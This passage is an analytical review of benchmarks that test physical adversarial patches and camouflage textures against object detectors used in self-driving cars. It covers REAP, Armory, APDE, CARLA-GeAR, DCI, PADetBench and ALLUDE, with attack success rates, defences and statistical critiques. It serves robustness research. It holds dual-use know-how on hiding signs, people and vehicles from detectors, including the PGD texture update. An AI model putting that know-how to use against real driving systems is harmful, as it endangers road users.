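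The benchmark has two versions. REAP has 100 classes of sign, while the simpler REAP-S sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. The original 2022 paper had only the simpler version and called it REAP, so readers may need to check which one a study used. The claim looks weaker on REAP-S. The text of the revised paper gives an increase in missed signs of 8 to 12 points for the small patch, but its table shows much larger increases: from 20.2% to 50.5% for Faster R-CNN, from 17.1% to 48.6% for YOLOF and from 12.8% to 36.2% for DINO.

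The averages also combine very different results for different signs. On REAP-S, the small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 89% of small diamond signs but only 6% of large ones. The same patch covers more than twice as much of a small diamond as of a large one. The scoring may widen the gap, because mistaking a small diamond for a large one counts as a successful attack. Each of the 11 groups has equal weight in the average, although more than half of the signs are round. Weighting the groups by their number of signs would lower Faster R-CNN's attack success rate from 39% to about 32%.

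An attacker could probably do better than these figures suggest. Hingun and colleagues limited the attacker to five photographs per class (50 in REAP-S) to save the rest for testing, and they acknowledge that more might help. REAP therefore gives good evidence about how two known attacks perform under this limit, but it cannot establish how effective patches could be at most.

### Doubts about adversarial training

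Adversarial training adds attacks to a detector's training images so that the detector learns to find objects despite them. It worked well for Faster R-CNN, keeping the miss rate below 14% even with two large patches, but YOLOF still missed 57.7% of the signs in that case. Oddly, DINO missed fewer signs with a patch than without one. Hingun and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted by learning to recognize particular attack patterns.

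The researchers therefore tried stronger attacks on REAP-S. They made a separate patch for each sign and let the attacker know exactly how it would appear in the photograph. At the small patch size, these attacks succeeded on 16.0% of signs for the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, 28.2% for YOLOF and 2.7% for DINO. The researchers call this an upper bound for weaker attackers. However, the attacks required so much computation that they stopped after 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000, and a better algorithm might have found stronger patches.

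The researchers also covered whole signs with a 50-inch patch. The adversarially trained DINO failed on 66% of the signs, while all the other detectors failed on more than 99%. It may have recognized the outline, which is often enough on REAP-S because the groups differ only in shape and size. On the 100-class version, the attack succeeded on 78%. The researchers also consider that the attack may have been too weak. The patch may also have helped the detector, because each patch targets one class of sign and a detector trained on such patches might learn to infer the class from the pattern.

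Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the trained detectors are robust on this task, but ask for more research before anyone fully trusts the result. Adversarial training is a sensible baseline for new defences on REAP. Researchers should test each new defence against attacks designed specifically for it, and run those attacks until they stop improving.

### Green panels in Armory

Armory takes its measurements from a green panel in the scene instead of a road sign. The dataset records the panel's corners and how the scene's light has changed its colour. During a test, software fits the new patch into the panel's outline and adjusts the patch's colours in the same way. REAP has to guess the light from a sign with its own colours and lettering, but Armory does not, because the panel's true colour is known.

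The testbed comes from Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* credits the programme's tools, including APRICOT, to Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. DARPA (2021) described Armory, on its public release, as a way to test defences against known attacks and get repeatable results. Armory does this through "scenarios", which specify the images, the model, the attacker's goal and powers, and the scores.

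Armory's *Scenarios* describes the scenario for Dynamic APRICOT (DAPRICOT). The attacker must make a Faster R-CNN detector report a chosen COCO object at the patch. The green panel sets the patch's shape and size. The dataset has 15 scenes, each with three panel shapes at three distances and three heights, photographed from three camera angles, for a total of 1,215 images. Armory groups the three camera angles into one example, which gives 81 examples for development and 324 for testing. The images have no labels for ordinary background objects, so DAPRICOT cannot measure whether a patch hides them.

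DAPRICOT's scenes are less real than its name suggests. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, report that its makers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with custom objects. DAPRICOT results therefore should not count as results on real photographs, although the green-panel method would work equally well with a camera and a real panel.

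Patch size made little difference to the baseline results. Armory reports that Robust DPatch achieved its target in 51% of cases with small panels, 61% with medium ones and 55% with large ones. The defence in these tests was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Robust DPatch did slightly better with compression than without, but a test size of 100 is too small to conclude that compression helps the attacker.

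Armory's other scenarios with green panels openly use CARLA scenes. In the detection scenario, the attacker tries to make a detector perform worse in any way, such as by hiding objects or creating false ones. Some versions add a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports these results for undefended detectors on the test sets. Each cell shows the score without the attack, then with it.

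| Scene and sensors | Attack | Images | mAP | Objects that disappear | False objects per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, colour | Robust DPatch | 20 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 16% → 32% | 4.10 → 4.80 |
| Street, colour | Adversarial Patch | 20 | 0.79 → 0.38 | 16% → 40% | 4.10 → 42.55 |
| Street, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 20 | 0.90 → 0.50 | 3% → 21% | 1.00 → 22.55 |
| Overhead, colour | Adversarial Patch | 15 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 42% → 81% | 3.6 → 54.1 |
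| Overhead, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 15 | 0.58 → 0.19 | 39% → 72% | 0.8 → 15.8 |

Adversarial Patch does much more damage than Robust DPatch on the same street images, so Robust DPatch alone is a weak test of a defence. Armory's version of Adversarial Patch can calculate gradients through the rendering step, while its version of Robust DPatch cannot. The attacks differ in other ways too, but the gap is a good reason to prefer a differentiable test.

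The separate error counts help explain the fall in mAP. On the street images, the detector reported about ten times as many false objects with Adversarial Patch as without it, and the share of objects that disappeared rose from 16% to 40%. The disappearance rate is more useful than mAP for assessing missed pedestrians, because mAP mixes both kinds of error.

With so few images, the results are best treated as a check that the software works. The street development set has 31 images, and a difference of 0.07 in mAP over 20 images could come from one or two unusual scenes. An older version of Armory's *Scenarios* gives results for only ten images per patch size. Armory also could not run Adversarial Patch against the defended colour-only detectors, where readers would most want a result, because its version of JPEG compression was not fully differentiable.

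The rules for the attacker changed between versions, which might greatly change what a reader concludes about depth cameras. In the older version, the attacker could change only the colour image, and the two-sensor detector's mAP fell by at most 0.04. The current version also allows changes to the depth image, and mAP fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The attack and the images changed as well, so the two results are not a controlled comparison. The street test used a depth change of three metres, which an ordinary flat print could hardly produce.

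In the video scenarios, the attacker tries to make software lose track of pedestrians and must use the same pattern in every frame. The single-pedestrian test has 20 videos. In the older results, the attack reduced the average overlap between the tracker's box and the person from 0.59 to 0.18, and compressing the video did not raise it.

The method fails more easily on video because the recorded corners must be correct in every frame. poloclub's *Method to Compute Green Screen Coordinates*, the notes to a correction program, reports that in some frames of the multi-person tracking data, the recorded corners move relative to the scene. A patch that should be fixed to a wall would then slide across it. The program recalculates the corners from a frame where they are correct. Users of this data can check for the problem by watching a few rendered videos before trusting the scores.

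Even with correct corners, colour correction cannot reproduce every effect of light. Liu and colleagues compare three patches in a simulated street. The plainly pasted one lies in a shaded area but has no shadow on it. The colour-corrected one blends in better but still has visible flaws. The third is part of the simulated scene, so the simulator gives it the same shadows and reflections as its surroundings. The green-panel method also cannot wrap a pattern around a three-dimensional object such as a car.

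### Comparing defences with APDE

Zheng and colleagues gave up much of this realism in their 2025 benchmark, APDE, to compare many defences at once. They ran 13 attacks against 11 detectors, though five of the attacks covered only one or two detectors each. This produced 94 types of patch, and they pasted each into 1,000 photographs from two public collections, making 94,000 images. In the tests of hiding attacks, every labelled person gets a patch. The paper describes rotating and scaling the patches but does not mention a light correction like REAP's.

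APDE's main advantage over older sets is that it includes patches made specifically for each of the 11 detectors. The images are ready to download, and users can paste new patches into the same photographs. Each photograph appears many times with different patches, so anyone training a defence on APDE should keep all copies of a photograph together in either the training data or the test data.

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences, and the table below includes nine of them. The scores are average precision for detecting people, from 0 to 100. The "worst case" is the lowest score across all detectors and hiding attacks. The scores on clean images, from the paper's supplement, show how much a defence harms detection when there is no patch.

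| Defence | Average under attack | Worst case under attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
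| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

The researchers rank NutNet first. Its average is less than a point higher than PAD's or NAPGuard's, but its worst case is clearly better. NAPGuard causes almost no drop in performance on clean images, while NutNet causes a drop of about three points, so someone who expects attacks to be rare might prefer NAPGuard. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

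The remaining two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, offer mathematical guarantees if the patches stay within set limits. Zheng and colleagues tested them separately under such limits. With one patch per scene, ObjectSeeker scored 69.16 on the detector YOLOv3, compared with 87.42 for NutNet. These scores do not measure the value of the guarantee, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

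The most useful finding is that a defence should be scored by whether the detector finds the person after the defence is applied. Many defences locate the patch and then erase it, and some earlier studies judged them only by how accurately they located it. In APDE, NAPGuard locates patches best, but NutNet defends best. On images with AdvPatch patches, NAPGuard's outlines overlapped the true ones by 65% and NutNet's by only 21%, yet the people-detection scores were close, at 74.36 and 72.32. An outline that includes some background gets a low overlap score but can still remove the whole patch.

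Zheng and colleagues add that the average precision for the attacked object agrees well with defence performance. This is nearly true by definition, because they measure defence performance by whether the detector finds the object. A study of a defence should still report detection of the real objects, with and without an attack, and treat patch location as a secondary measure.

Patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog, were harder to defend against. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is because they differ from the patches on which the defences were trained. Earlier researchers had blamed the patches' fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking and other patches differed little in this respect. The natural-looking attacks were also weaker, so there was much less damage for a defence to undo. Without a defence, people-detection scores were 73.48 and 71.23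 for the two natural-looking attacks, compared with 33.89 for AdvPatch.

Retraining three defences on APDE supports the argument about training data. Their scores rose by an average of 15.09 points, with a median of about 8, across seven attacks, including two not in the training data. Segment and Complete's rise from 4.17 to 71.29 on one of the unfamiliar attacks accounts for more than three points of the average. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT instead lowered its score on that attack from 52.21 to 43.85, which suggests that APRICOT's 60 patches are too similar to train a defence well against other attacks.

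The researchers' adaptive attacks easily bypassed Segment and Complete but had little effect on PAD. This result may overstate PAD's robustness. The attackers could not calculate gradients through PAD, so they only required the patch to blend in with its surroundings. An attack that approximated the gradients might do better, so PAD's robustness should count as provisional until someone has tried one.

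Zheng and colleagues tested whether the rankings hold for printed patches by running the defences on their 540 phone frames, which show 30 of the patches at different distances, angles and light levels. The attacks became weaker with distance, and the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on. Most defences that had done well on pasted patches, including NAPGuard, also did well on printed ones.

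PAD was the exception, and several defences with lower digital scores overtook it. It still found and erased the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and erased them too. There was little sign of this on clean digital images, where it scored only 1.3 points below the undefended detector. The check used 540 frames for 30 patches, and 18 frames per patch are too few to cover every combination of three distances, five light levels and the full range of angles. The check can expose a failure like PAD's, but it can't reliably rank defences whose scores are close.

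## Testing detectors in simulated scenes with identical conditions

Rendering a patch into a photograph keeps the scene fixed but limits the tester to the light and viewpoint in the photograph. In a simulator, the tester can choose both. The main suites use CARLA, which runs on the commercial game engine Unreal Engine, or scenes taken from it. A script sets the height of the sun, the amount of rain and fog, and the position of the camera, then adds cars and pedestrians in random places. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so a second run with the same seed produces the same street. The tester can then change the pattern on a car or billboard and record the scene again, and the two sets of images will differ only in the pattern.

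The simulator applies the adversarial pattern as a texture, a flat image wrapped around an object, and renders it with the same shadows and haze as the rest of the scene. It usually doesn't model printing, so the texture keeps the exact colours of the file, including any that a printer could not reproduce.

Matched images also make small differences easier to interpret. Suppose texture A hides a car in 30 of 50 scenes and texture B hides it in 24 of the same 50. If A succeeded in every scene where B did, plus six more, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. If A alone succeeded in 16 scenes and B alone in 10, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 33% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so users of these suites should compare results image by image.

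Before the CARLA suites, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) presented AttackScenes as the first standardized virtual test set for physical attacks, and reported that their own attack beat earlier attacks both in these scenes and in physical tests. All of these suites score a vision model's output for an image. They do not test whether a car would brake in time, which requires simulating the whole driving system.

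### Billboards and trucks in CARLA-GeAR

*CARLA-GeAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) is a tool that generates new test images on request. It puts a patch on a roadside billboard or the back of a truck and labels the images for four tasks: 2D object detection, 3D object detection, estimating the distance to each point, and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" to every pixel. The tool is free to download.

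The 2024 journal version comes with images of ten situations, nine with billboards and one with a truck. Each situation has 150 images without a patch, for designing and checking an attack, and several test sets of 50 images. One test set has a patch made for the network under test, another has a random patch, and a third has no patch. The test sets all use the same seed, so Nesti and colleagues provide the control that APRICOT lacks.

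Unreal Engine is not differentiable, so Nesti and colleagues design the patch by pasting it into the images digitally, using the recorded positions of the camera and billboard. For the test, they import the finished patch into CARLA, where the engine renders it. Generating 50 test images takes about eight minutes.

They used the images to test several defences. Three methods of flagging attacked images mostly worked well, but all did poorly in the truck situation and two of the billboard situations. Other methods mask the patch. In six situations where the patches had little effect on the segmentation network DDRNet, masking made its results worse. The attacks did not adapt to the defences, so the scores may overstate how well the defences work.

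For object detection, mAP barely changed under the attacks, although Nesti and colleagues could see the patches' effects in the output. They note that CARLA's labels are often too fine-grained and that other objects may block the view of a labeled object. A detector will miss many such objects with or without a patch, which reduces the attack's effect on mAP. Users should therefore also report what happens to the objects near the patch.

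Weather made little difference to the attacks, but Nesti and colleagues tried only five mild settings. They left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not trained on such images.

Results from a shared tool may not be comparable, since users can change the scenes. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tests a defence in just one of the billboard situations, with different objects placed there at random, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of Nesti and colleagues.

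### Camouflaged cars in DCI

Tests that use only flat patches on billboards leave out attacks that cover a whole vehicle. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, tested three such attacks, DAS, FCA and ASA, on a model of an Audi E-Tron. Their Discrete and Continuous Instant-level (DCI) dataset has a broad collection of views from more than 20,000 positions, and seven scenes, such as a parking lot and a traffic circle. Each of the seven scenes appears at clear noon, on a clear night and at a wet, cloudy sunset.

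DCI draws the background with CARLA and the car with a differentiable renderer. It then uses a mask to lay the car over the background, much as REAP adds a patch to a photograph. Earlier versions of this two-renderer method passed only the positions of the car and camera from CARLA to the differentiable renderer, so the car looked equally bright at noon and at night. Zhang and colleagues also pass on the direction, strength and colour of the light. But the car is still a separate picture, and any remaining mismatch with the background could affect the detector.

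Their main results come from the broad collection. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered the average precision for cars.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASA | 23.8 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| FCA | 8.6 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| DAS | 8.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 7.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ASA is about twice as effective as the other attacks. Most of this advantage comes from the results on YOLOv3. Without that detector, the averages are 9.9 for ASA, 7.3 for FCA and 7.0 for DAS, and ASA did no better than DAS against YOLOv6.

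Results from the specific scenes are harder to interpret. In a left turn at noon, all three attacks raised YOLOv3's average precision, from 42 to between 56 and 70. In the parking lot, the detectors averaged only about 30 with the car's ordinary paint, which left less room for an attack to lower the score. DCI also has no random texture for comparison, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from that of an unusual paint job.

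Two of the paper's broader conclusions are weak. Zhang and colleagues write that results were similar in different weather, but in the traffic circle YOLOv3 scored 77 on the unaltered car at noon and 39 at night. They also suggest that attacks may be approaching a limit, because the three attacks produced similar precision-recall curves in the parking lot. Three attacks on one car, in a scene where detectors already perform poorly, are not enough to establish a limit for attacks in general.

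The dataset is also hard to obtain. In *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, a longer version of the study, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say it is available only on request because they plan to use it in further research.

### The design of PADetBench

PADetBench covers far more attacks and detectors than DCI, and its code and images are public. Lian and colleagues imported 23 published attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs into CARLA and ran 48 detectors on the resulting images. For each attack on vehicles or people, they generated 7,200 images by combining every option in this list:

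- 3 objects
- 10 weather conditions
- 2 camera heights, expressed as vertical angles
- 8 directions around the object
- 5 distances
- 3 locations

Every attack is tested under the same 7,200 combinations of conditions, along with a clean version and a version with random noise. These combinations cover just nine pairings of object and location, each shown from 80 viewpoints in 10 kinds of weather. The images are therefore much more useful for measuring how distance or weather affects an attack on these objects than for predicting how well it would work on other cars or streets.

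Lian and colleagues report 8,256 evaluations, counting each detector's run on one dataset as one evaluation. The main part has 24 datasets: 20 with attacks, two clean and two with random noise. All 48 detectors ran on the full version of each dataset and on six smaller versions of 100 images, which isolate factors such as weather or distance. That makes 24 × 48 × 7 = 8,064 evaluations. Four traffic-sign datasets add 4 × 48 = 192. The 2024 preprint had only the first 8,064 evaluations and 20 attacks, so it helps to check which version a later study used.

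To test a new attack, a user imports its texture into CARLA and generates the same views. Users can add new detectors through MMDetection, a widely used library. They can also choose from more than 40 vehicles and 40 pedestrians, but results are comparable with the published ones only for the objects used in the published tests.

### The case for recall

Lian and colleagues use mean average recall (mAR) as their main metric. They argue that a hiding attack is meant to maximize the share of real objects that the detector misses, which is 1 minus recall, so recall directly measures how well the attack works. Mean average precision also depends on false positives, so an attack could lower it by making the detector report extra objects, even if the detector still finds the target.

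This argument works well for hiding attacks, but recall would completely miss the effect of an appearing attack. Recall also depends heavily on which boxes the test counts. If the test accepts boxes with very low confidence, a detector can have high recall for a car that a real system would ignore. Users should therefore report the confidence threshold along with the recall.

Lian and colleagues also report mAP, and they give both metrics at stricter settings labelled "50:95". These numbers are usually thresholds for the overlap between boxes, so the stricter scores mainly reflect how precisely the detector locates an object, although Lian and colleagues present them as a way to detect drops in confidence.

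### Results for cars and people

The detectors' average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles and by less than 20% for people. These are relative falls, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.45 counts as 50%. The strongest vehicle attack, ACTIVE, had a success rate above 70% against some detectors, but other attacks stayed below 20%. Some attacks on people had negative success rates, which means detectors found more people with the pattern than without it.

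Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks worked better because their designers optimized them in three dimensions, while most attacks on people use flat patches. In support of this, the best attack on people was AdvTexture, whose design takes some account of three-dimensional shape. But both the target and the attack differ in this comparison, so people may instead be harder to hide.

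Detectors differed greatly in how well they resisted the attacks. The YOLO models, RTMDet, DDQ, and a detector that uses the EfficientNet network resisted them best. Detectors with high accuracy on ordinary images were not reliably more resistant.

The random-noise images change how these results look. The table gives mAP for vehicles at an IoU of 0.5 and success rates calculated with PADetBench's formula, 1 − M_attack / M_clean.

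| Detector | Clean | Random noise | ACTIVE | "Success" of noise | Success of ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.636 | 0.114 | 0.048 | 82% | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.772 | 0.375 | 0.141 | 51% | 82% |
| EfficientNet | 0.881 | 0.711 | 0.506 | 19% | 43% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.929 | 0.791 | 0.761 | 15% | 18% |
| YOLOv5 | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.744 | 14% | 16% |

In PADetBench, ACTIVE had a 92% success rate against DETR, but unoptimized noise achieved 82%. Against YOLOv8, six of the eight vehicle attacks were less effective than the noise. The control is imperfect, because Lian and colleagues limited how far the noise could change each pixel, and a patch that covers part of a car should be compared with noise on the same part. Still, a success rate from PADetBench means little without the noise result for the same detector.

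### Why attacks did worse than in their original papers

Many attacks were less effective in PADetBench than their designers had reported. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark's detectors are newer and more robust than those the attacks were first tested on, and its conditions are more varied and difficult.

They tested the second explanation by removing the rain, snow, fog, night scenes and long distances, then running several attacks against YOLOv7, as in the original ACTIVE paper. The attacks became notably more effective, which is good evidence that some of the earlier results depended on favourable conditions. The first explanation also fits the results, since most of the attacks performed poorly against the newest detectors.

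A third reason for a poor result in PADetBench may be that the attack does not transfer to a new car or task, even if it works well on its original target. A texture that covers a whole car fits one particular 3D model, whose file specifies which part of the flat image goes on which part of the body. On a model with a different layout, the pattern is scrambled. Some of the vehicle patterns also came from attacks on other systems, such as ones that estimate distance or detect objects from the air.

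### Simulated images and real ones

PADetBench's advantage over physical tests depends on simulated results predicting real ones well. Lian and colleagues do not list a comparison with real photographs among their experiments. Their appendix has a "mini-test" in which readers try to pick out the simulated images in a set before learning that Unreal Engine produced all of them. The images may well fool people, but that would not show that an attack that works on a simulated car also works on a real one.

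In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), however, the standard versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 did worse on CARLA images, so the researchers retrained both models on simulated images before attacking them. Nesti and colleagues also used CARLA images to adjust three of their networks, and they acknowledge a clear difference between CARLA and real photographs. Retraining makes the scores on unattacked images more sensible, but the test then measures a different model from the one people use.

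The best evidence in these studies comes from an outdoor billboard test by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, part of their earlier work on the attack that CARLA-GeAR uses. They optimized patches against segmentation networks in CARLA, then printed one on a billboard. They found the attacks notably less effective in the real world and questioned their practical relevance. This suggests that simulated success rates can be too high, although we cannot estimate the size of the error for detectors from one kind of attack on segmentation networks.

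A simulator could rank attacks correctly even if all of its success rates were too high. To check this, researchers would need to print several attacks and compare their ranking in matched real scenes with their ranking in the simulator.

### How ALLUDE renders an attack

In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) try to remove one source of error by having the game engine draw every pattern. They object to pasting patterns over a green panel, as Armory does in its CARLA scenarios, because errors of a couple of pixels in the panel's corners make the patch shift from frame to frame, and the pasted pattern does not respond properly to the scene's light.

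Phute and colleagues say that the shifting patch makes attacks look stronger and defences weaker than they are. They show the problem in images but do not measure how much it changes a detector's score. The shift could sometimes make attacks look weaker instead, since a badly aligned patch might lose part of its effect.

ALLUDE joins Unreal Engine to Mitsuba 3, a differentiable renderer. Unreal first records the scene and the camera's path. Mitsuba then draws a batch of frames with the current texture, and the detector's errors on these frames determine how each pixel of the texture should change. Unreal imports the improved texture, and the cycle repeats. One of the available optimization methods, projected gradient descent (PGD), updates the texture as follows:

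x_{t+1} = Π_ε(x_t + α · sign(∇L))

Here x_t is the texture after t steps, and ∇L measures how each pixel of the texture affects the loss L, which the attacker wants to increase. Each step raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, α. The projection Π_ε then keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. In the main experiment, ε was 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel could change by about half the full range.

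ALLUDE's gradients come from Mitsuba, so they are approximate for Unreal's images. But unlike DCI, ALLUDE does not have to overlay a separately rendered car on the background. It works with CARLA's towns and objects in a recent version of Unreal, runs on Linux and Windows, and its code is public.

### Sampling 100 of 5,400 configurations

ALLUDE includes 10 objects (each in its own scene), 9 weather conditions, 5 camera paths, 4 optimization methods and 3 detectors, which make 5,400 combinations. Phute and colleagues tested 100 of them, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over the options for each factor. For example, each object appears 10 times, with different combinations of the other factors.

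In 14 of the 100 cases, the detector could not find the object even without an attack. In the other 86, an attack counted as successful if it pushed the object's mAP below 0.5, and 40 did. Phute and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the 86 outcomes and measured how much worse it fitted when they removed each factor.

| Factor | Loss of fit without it | p-value | Range of success rates |
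|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 0.002 | 0% (fire hydrant) to 100% (traffic light) |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 | 20% (flyover) to 78% (fixed, elevated) |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 | not given |
| Optimization method | 2% | 0.51 | 41% to 57% |
| Detector | under 1% | 0.75 | 38% (YOLOv11) to 56% (Faster R-CNN) |

Attack success depended most clearly on the target object. Attacks hid the traffic light in all 8 scorable cases and the bus in 8 of 10, but the pedestrian in only 1 of 10 and the fire hydrant in none. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognize people and hydrants largely by their outlines, which a surface pattern cannot change. ALLUDE optimized the pedestrian's clothing in three dimensions and still rarely succeeded, which casts some doubt on the idea that attacks on people fail in PADetBench mainly because the attacks are flat.

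Each object appeared in only one scene, however, so the background may account for some of the differences. The engine also applies textures differently to different objects, and the attack could change only the pedestrian's clothes and the face of the stop sign. Attacks may also have failed because the textures were not optimized for long enough. Each texture received 4 to 80 gradient calculations, while attacks in REAP normally ran for 1,000 steps.

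The attack success rate was 78% with a fixed elevated camera but 41% with a fixed frontal one, which was lower than with a close orbit (65%) or a wide one (45%). These results only partly support Phute and colleagues' claims that success falls as the camera path becomes more complex and that fixed cameras are the easiest to attack.

The sample is too small to show that the other factors have no effect. The statistical model has 26 predictors for 86 outcomes, or about three outcomes per predictor. Even the overall success rate of 46.5% has a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 57%. If the scorable cases were spread evenly across the detectors, each had about 29, and the interval for the 18-point gap between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11 would run from about −7 to 43 points, which includes zero. Phute and colleagues draw no conclusion from the order of the detectors.

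ALLUDE's results are also compatible with those of PADetBench, where the choice of detector mattered greatly. PADetBench uses existing textures that other researchers designed for older models. ALLUDE optimizes a new texture for each detector, which may defeat even detectors that resist the existing textures.

In these 100 cases, ALLUDE tested each texture in the same weather it was optimized for, but an attacker could not repaint a car whenever the weather changed. The lack of a significant weather effect therefore does not show how well a single texture would work in different weather.

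### Random textures and moving cameras

Phute and colleagues tested that separately by applying fixed textures to an Audi E-Tron. They compared ordinary paint, random noise, three published attacks (CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA) and their own texture, made for the detector DETR. The table shows some of DETR's mAP scores, which are lower when the car is better hidden. The first four columns are for a fixed, elevated camera and the last three for moving cameras at clear noon.

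| Texture | Clear noon | Dusk | Night | Light rain | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ALLUDE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
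| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

At night, all four optimized textures hid the car completely, but so did random noise. The night test therefore gives no evidence that optimization helped. At clear noon, random noise had no effect, while RAUCA and ALLUDE still hid the car, so their patterns must have made the difference.

ALLUDE's texture reduced the detection score to 0.00 in all nine weather conditions, and Phute and colleagues describe it as effective in each. But random noise alone reduced the score to 0.10 or less in five of the nine, so only the other four provide much evidence that the pattern itself is effective.

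The same problem may affect the 40 successes in the larger sample. Each of those textures started as random noise, but Phute and colleagues compared the results with the clean object and not with noise. Some of the attacks might therefore have succeeded before any optimization. Anyone who uses ALLUDE should test a random texture in every configuration and attribute to the attack only the effect beyond what the random texture produces.

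The scores of exactly 0.00 and 1.00 also need some caution, because the 48 frames behind each score come from a fixed camera and are nearly identical. Each score is closer to a single observation than to 48, and moving the camera slightly might change it completely.

With moving cameras, no texture came close to hiding the car throughout. ALLUDE's score rose from 0.00 to between 0.76 and 0.95, and RAUCA's to between 0.49 and 0.59. Phute and colleagues say that every texture weakened substantially, which is true if we compare the average over the three moving cameras with the average over the nine weather conditions. At clear noon, though, CAMOU and FCA could not weaken because they had not worked from the fixed camera either.

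Random noise averaged 0.76 over the three moving cameras, compared with 0.81 for CAMOU and FCA, 0.83 for ALLUDE and 0.54 for RAUCA. So three of the four optimized textures hid the car slightly less well than noise did.

The way the textures were made probably explains some of this. Phute and colleagues optimized theirs for one camera position at noon in clear weather, where it worked perfectly, and then left it unchanged. *RAUCA* (2024) optimized its texture in 16 kinds of weather, with 20 locations for each. That texture had the best results with moving cameras, even though it was made for YOLOv3, an older detector, and not for DETR.

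## Testing whole driving systems in simulation

PADetBench and ALLUDE would count a stop sign missed in one image as an error, but a car might still stop for the sign because other programs process the detector's output before the car responds. A tracker combines detections from successive frames into a record of each object. A planner uses these records to choose a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Some cars also have lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, or a map that already shows the sign.

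A system-level test has a simulated car drive past the attack and records whether the car crashes, runs a stop sign or completes its route. These tests are usually closed-loop, which means the car's braking and steering change what its camera captures next.

A tracker typically starts a record of an object after several detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, requires 4 detections and 6 misses. If a patch hid a sign in 60% of frames and the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in any given six consecutive frames would be 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For a patch that hid it in 90% of frames, the chance would be about 53%.

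The patch also has to make the detector miss the sign at the right distance. A car at speed v braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph with hard braking of 6 m/s². A patch that works only at 40 metres leaves the car time to detect the sign and stop, while one that works only at 5 metres is usually too late because the car is already braking.

In their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found system-level tests in only 25.4% of the works they reviewed on attacks and defences for self-driving cars. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the figure was 7.4%.

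### Stop-sign attacks in the 2023 study

Later researchers often cite a result from *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). For that paper, Wang, Luo and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with three published attacks and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges, with at least 400 frames per range.

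The test in the driving simulator SVL took the true position of the sign and randomly deleted detections at the rates measured on the road. The simulator never had to draw the patch, so doubts about the realism of simulated images do not apply. The rest of the driving system was a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo, and controllers that included one from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

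The attacks had average success rates of 5.2% to 71.2% against the detectors, but the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Each combination had 10 runs. For any one combination, zero violations in 10 runs is consistent with a true violation rate as high as 31%, but if every combination had a rate that high, some violations would almost certainly have occurred.

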